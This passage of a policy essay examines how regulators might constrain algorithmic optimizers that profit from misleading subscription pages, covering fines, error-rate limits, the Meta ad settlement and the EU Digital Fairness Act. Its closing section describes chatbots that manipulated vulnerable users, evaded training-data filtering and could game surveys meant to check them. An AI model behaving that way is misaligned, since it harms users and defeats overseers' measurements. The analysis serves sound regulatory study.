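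The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the penalty. In the subscription example, the misleading page brought in 130 more mistaken subscribers than the honest one, and earned $1,600 more when mistaken subscribers stayed for four months. An expected penalty of about $12 per mistaken subscriber would cancel that gain. But if a company sees only a one-in-twenty chance of being penalized, the penalty would have to be about $246 per mistaken subscriber. The Amazon case was only the third in which the FTC had won a civil penalty under ROSCA, so companies may reasonably consider the risk small. Willis likewise attributes weak enforcement to too few resources and penalties too small to deter.

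There is little evidence on whether fines change companies' practices. Google added a "Reject all" button after its French fine, and Amazon simplified its pages while the FTC was investigating, before it paid anything. But the FTC alleged that JustAnswer moved its monthly fee into the small print in about mid-2024, a year after the agency sued Amazon. These are single cases, and a proper study would compare penalized companies with similar unpenalized ones.

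The closest thing to a before-and-after study comes from the privacy group noyb, which in 2021 sent more than 500 companies draft complaints about their cookie notices and threatened to file them. By noyb's count, the companies corrected 42% of the violations within about a month, but 82% of companies had not corrected all of theirs. The study had no comparison group, and noyb was judging the success of its own campaign.

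Even a large fine affects an optimizer only if managers respond to the risk by changing the metric. The software that chose the misleading page has data on this week's sign-ups, which will never include a penalty imposed five years later. Amazon seems to have changed its pages without changing the metric.

### Willis's limit on the optimizer

Willis proposes a presumption that a business caused the false beliefs it profits from, so the rule would depend on what customers believe. Willis includes the false belief that no transaction took place, which fits the FTC's account of people who joined Prime by accident.

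Companies would then have a reason to program their algorithms to "produce accurate consumer beliefs" and to pursue profit only within that limit. Willis also considers restricting what machines control and using targeting to benefit customers. For instance, software that can learn which customers find a page confusing could show them a plainer one.

An ordinary sign-up optimizer looks for the page *x* with the most sign-ups, *S(x)*. A constrained optimizer looks for the page with the highest *S(x)* among those where *M(x)/S(x)* is below some limit. Here *M(x)* is the number of people who sign up by mistake, which is difficult to measure.

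### A worked example with a 2% limit

Suppose the limit on mistaken enrolments is 2%, and the subscription company adds a third page, C, to the two it already has.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | 400 | 500 | 390 |
| Mistaken sign-ups | 20 | 150 | 4 |
| Share mistaken | 5% | 30% | 1% |
| Informed sign-ups | 380 | 350 | 386 |

The software has to choose version C, which gets the fewest sign-ups, but the people who sign up are the best informed. Version A also fails the 2% limit, although it is the more honest of the original pages. Whether that limit is fair depends on the baseline error rate, which a regulator could estimate by testing the clearest page it can write.

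To measure the rate, the company could contact randomly chosen subscribers a day after they join and ask what they signed up for and what they will pay next month. Anyone who doesn't know a charge is coming would count as mistaken. With 1,000 replies, the company could use a page only if 12 or fewer people were mistaken. A page with a true rate of exactly 2% would pass by luck about 4% of the time, and a page with a true rate of 1% would pass about 79% of the time.

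A search over many pages undermines that safeguard. If all 243 pages had a true rate of 2%, about nine would pass by luck, and the software would pick whichever of the nine sold the most. The company would need to survey a new group of customers about that page before relying on it.

People who don't know they have joined may also ignore an email survey about their membership. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new subscribers are mistaken. If 40% of the informed subscribers reply but only 10% of the mistaken ones do, the company gets 380 correct answers and five wrong ones. It would measure an error rate of 1.3%, when the true rate is 5%. An optimizer that uses the measured rate would favour pages whose confused customers don't answer surveys, even if nobody planned it.

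An average mistake rate can hide a group that the page misleads badly. If 9,000 of 10,000 sign-ups come from people on computers, with a mistake rate of 0.5%, and 1,000 come from people on phones late at night, with a rate of 15%, the total is 195 mistakes, or 1.95%, so the company complies. Software that can show different pages to different people would learn to concentrate the permitted mistakes where they bring in the most money. Applying the limit to each large group separately would help but would require many more surveys.

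The allowance is a weakness because a company with a million sign-ups could mislead almost 20,000 people and still comply. Requiring the company to also refund everyone who subscribed by mistake would give it less reason to approach the limit.

The company could also avoid surveys by relying on behaviour, as Amazon's refund programme does. Under the court's order, people who joined through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period get a refund automatically. This method costs little and doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it misses people who used benefits without realizing they were paying for them. As a permanent metric, it would also reward a company for activating benefits automatically. The order partly addresses this problem by not counting fast delivery that the customer would have received free without Prime.

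Small companies would struggle to meet such a rule. A shop with 100 visitors a day, about 4% of whom subscribe, would need more than eight months to get 1,000 replies even if every subscriber answered. The rule makes the most sense for companies large enough to run an optimizer.

### The limit on Meta's advertisements

A US settlement has already put a limit like this on a commercial algorithm, though to address discrimination rather than deception. In June 2022 the Justice Department alleged that Facebook's software discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics when delivering housing advertisements. Meta settled, so no court ruled on the claim. It paid about $115,000, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to change the algorithm.

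Meta built a system that compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with everyone the advertiser made eligible to see it. If the two groups differ, the system adjusts who sees the advertisement next. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference to 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of the advertisements covered, and by estimated race or ethnicity for 81%. An outside reviewer checked the results, and the court's oversight was due to last until June 2026.

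The payment was trivial for Meta, but the settlement constrained an optimizer more than most large fines do, because it required the company to measure a harm and meet a numerical target. However, Meta could meet that target without much benefit to anyone. Suppose men and women are equally eligible to see an advertisement, and Meta has shown it 600 times to men and 400 times to women. Meta could close the gap by showing it 200 more times to women or 200 fewer times to men.

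Basileal Imana and co-authors, who tested the system from outside in 2025, criticized the settlement for allowing the second approach. They found that the system reduced the differences, but advertisers paid more for each person they reached, so a given budget reached fewer people.

Deception is harder to limit in this way because server logs don't record what a subscriber believed about the price. Meta, by contrast, has records of each user's stated sex and of which advertisements that person saw, and it can estimate race.

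### Testing whether customers understand

Under the Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to support their customers' understanding. Where appropriate, firms must test important messages before sending them and monitor the results afterwards. The regulator expects them to put the same skill into this as into raising sales.

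The Duty's testing requirement is the most direct answer to a company that measures clicks and avoids learning about confusion. A lender that tested "pre-approved" only for clicks would be in a weak position under the Duty. But firms decide when testing is appropriate, and the Duty sets no maximum error rate. Firms also design the tests themselves, so they could ask easy questions or test people who already know the product. The Duty covers only financial services, so a shopping site or a video service has no such obligation.

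### Conflicts of interest and loyalty

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that use technology to predict, guide or optimize investors' behaviour. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, and disclosing it would not have been enough. A trading app that tested notifications to see which ones produced the most trades would have been an obvious target.

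Critics said the definition was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so nobody knows how well firms could have identified such conflicts. It would have been hard when raising a metric could benefit both the firm and the customer. For example, more trading earns money for some brokers and can also be what the customer wants.

*Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design* would extend a similar idea to all design by prohibiting wrongful self-dealing. It objects, among other things, that existing definitions focus on single choices and miss small losses that add up across many people. These are the kind of losses an optimizer can profit from unnoticed. To apply a loyalty test, a regulator could compare the company's metric with its customers' interests and ask what happened when the two conflicted.

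The problem with a duty of loyalty is deciding which companies owe it. People expect a financial adviser to put them first, but they know a shoe shop wants to sell them shoes. The duty is more convincing where people depend on a service for advice or have no practical way to check what it does. It could make ordinary persuasion unlawful if it applied to every sales page, unless courts interpreted "wrongful" fairly narrowly.

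### Consent to experiments

The DETOUR Act, a US bill, would require large online services to get users' informed consent before dividing them into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments. The services would also have to disclose those experiments regularly and have a review board approve them. A separate part of the bill would ban interfaces that impair users' choices in order to obtain consent or data. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer first introduced the bill in 2019, and Congress has not passed it.

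A company subject to the bill could not have shown half its visitors a lower first price without telling them, as StubHub did in 2015. But the bill would also restrict tests of clearer pages, and it was partly from such tests that Amazon and Hopper learned how much they gained from confusing customers. If experiments became much harder to run, companies might keep their existing pages, good or bad. People who agree to take part may also read more carefully than those who don't, which would make the results less reliable.

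The review board is the more promising part. It could examine the metric before a test begins and refuse any payment-page experiment that measures only sales, even though it couldn't read millions of possible pages. The board would need some independence from the team whose targets depend on the result.

### Europe's proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, a regulation to replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The act would replace the directive's 27 national versions with one directly applicable law, which is legally required before the Commission can enforce some of it centrally. The European Parliament and member governments have yet to take positions on the proposal.

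Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, not just to platforms. It would therefore cover the invented subscription company. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the largest cross-border cases. The rules would start to apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

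The proposal also lists designs that would always be unlawful. A leaked draft named ten, including fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The Commission could add to the list by delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power and think it should also cover unfair offline practices.

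Faster updates would help, but an optimizer can try a new page every hour, and the Commission can't add to its list nearly that fast. The general ban in Article 10 is therefore more useful against designs that aren't on the list yet. So is Article 29, which Sibony and colleagues describe as an outright ban on any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. If a company's software replaced a banned button with another design that had the same effect, a regulator could use Article 29 without waiting for the list to be updated.

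Neither the general ban nor the list would make a company measure what its customers understand. The European consumer organization BEUC proposed something closer to that in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which called for "fairness by design and by default" as part of the professional diligence that the law expects of every business. Albert, Sax and Helberger argue in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that manipulative designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, rules about interfaces will leave the main cause in place.

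In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, objects that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal also reports the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. That figure includes the value of lost time, so it isn't comparable with BEUC's estimate of at least €7.9 billion in annual financial harm from unfair digital practices.

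### The American subscription rule

The FTC has been trying to write a general rule for subscriptions. A federal appeals court struck down its 2024 "click-to-cancel" rule on procedural grounds in July 2025, before the rule had taken full effect. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, that revived the original 1973 rule, which covers only "prenotification plans". In these plans, typical of book clubs, the seller announces the next item and sends it unless the customer refuses.

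In March 2026 the agency started again with a request for comments. It offered no draft text and asked whether a new rule is needed, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). Comments were due by 13 April, after which the FTC could propose a rule or drop the idea, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). The FTC does not appear to have proposed any text by early December.

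Under Amazon's 2025 settlement order with the FTC, any new FTC rule on subscriptions would replace the order's requirements for Prime's pages while that rule remained in force. A weak rule could therefore loosen those requirements.

Enforcement has continued in the meantime. On 2 October the FTC, Utah and Nevada sued a contact lens retailer, alleging among other things that it didn't adequately disclose how to cancel automatic refills (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026)). New York City's own click-to-cancel rule, which took effect on 1 October, requires companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (2026)).

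### Dickinson's case for general law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that new technology seldom needs new law. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, and the largest companies have the most influence over the rules they write. Rules also go out of date because agencies take a long time to change them. He prefers to let judges apply old, general principles to each new case.

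The subscription rule supports Dickinson's last point. It was written for book clubs and is back in force more than 50 years later because its replacement failed on procedural grounds. Most of the enforcement cases also rest on general bans on deception or on the 2010 subscription law, and none needed a statute that mentioned A/B tests. Dickinson also cites evidence that after the GDPR took effect, developers created fewer new apps and markets became more concentrated. A rule that required 1,000 survey replies for every page could have a similar effect.

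Dickinson's argument is weaker against remedies that don't mention technology. Willis's presumption would come from judges and apply equally to a website, a telephone salesman and a chatbot, so it is arguably the kind of gradual adaptation he wants. Enforcing general law also requires proof, and a duty to keep test results would make cases easier to prove without regulating interface design.

### What would work for AI models

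Rules about particular screens do little to control what a chatbot writes, but they could govern the screens around the chat. A company could let a model recommend a subscription but keep the price, the renewal terms and the payment button on a page the model can't alter. The recommendation could still mislead customers, but they would see the real terms before paying.

Record-keeping requirements would transfer easily to systems that optimize if orders specified the right records. The list in the Credit Karma order covers surveys and A/B tests, but an order about a chatbot would also need to cover earlier versions of the model, the reward signals and their weights, and any warnings from testers.

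A limit on mistaken beliefs would be harder to apply, and the choice of which users to average over matters even more than it does for web pages. If a company were allowed a 2% failure rate across all conversations, it might find nothing wrong with the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, because the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour only in the vulnerable 2% of its users. The limit would have to apply to vulnerable users as a group, which means identifying them, and a model could use the same information to target them.

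The measurement also has to stay out of the training. If a company rewards its model for good answers to a survey about what users understood, the model may learn to influence the survey, much as the booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments got around the filtering of its training data. A company could train on one measure and have an outside auditor check the result with another that the training software never uses. The auditor would have to change the questions from time to time, because the company's staff could still learn them.

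Loyalty duties suit AI models better than they suit most shops, because people who ask a chatbot for medical or financial advice, or let an AI agent make purchases, rely on it much as they would on a professional. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover AI agents that act on people's behalf, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, though Sibony and colleagues leave open whether it would protect consumers well there. A simple first case for a loyalty duty would be a shopping agent that earned commission from sellers. It could recommend a more expensive hotel without saying anything false, and the customer might never see the alternatives.
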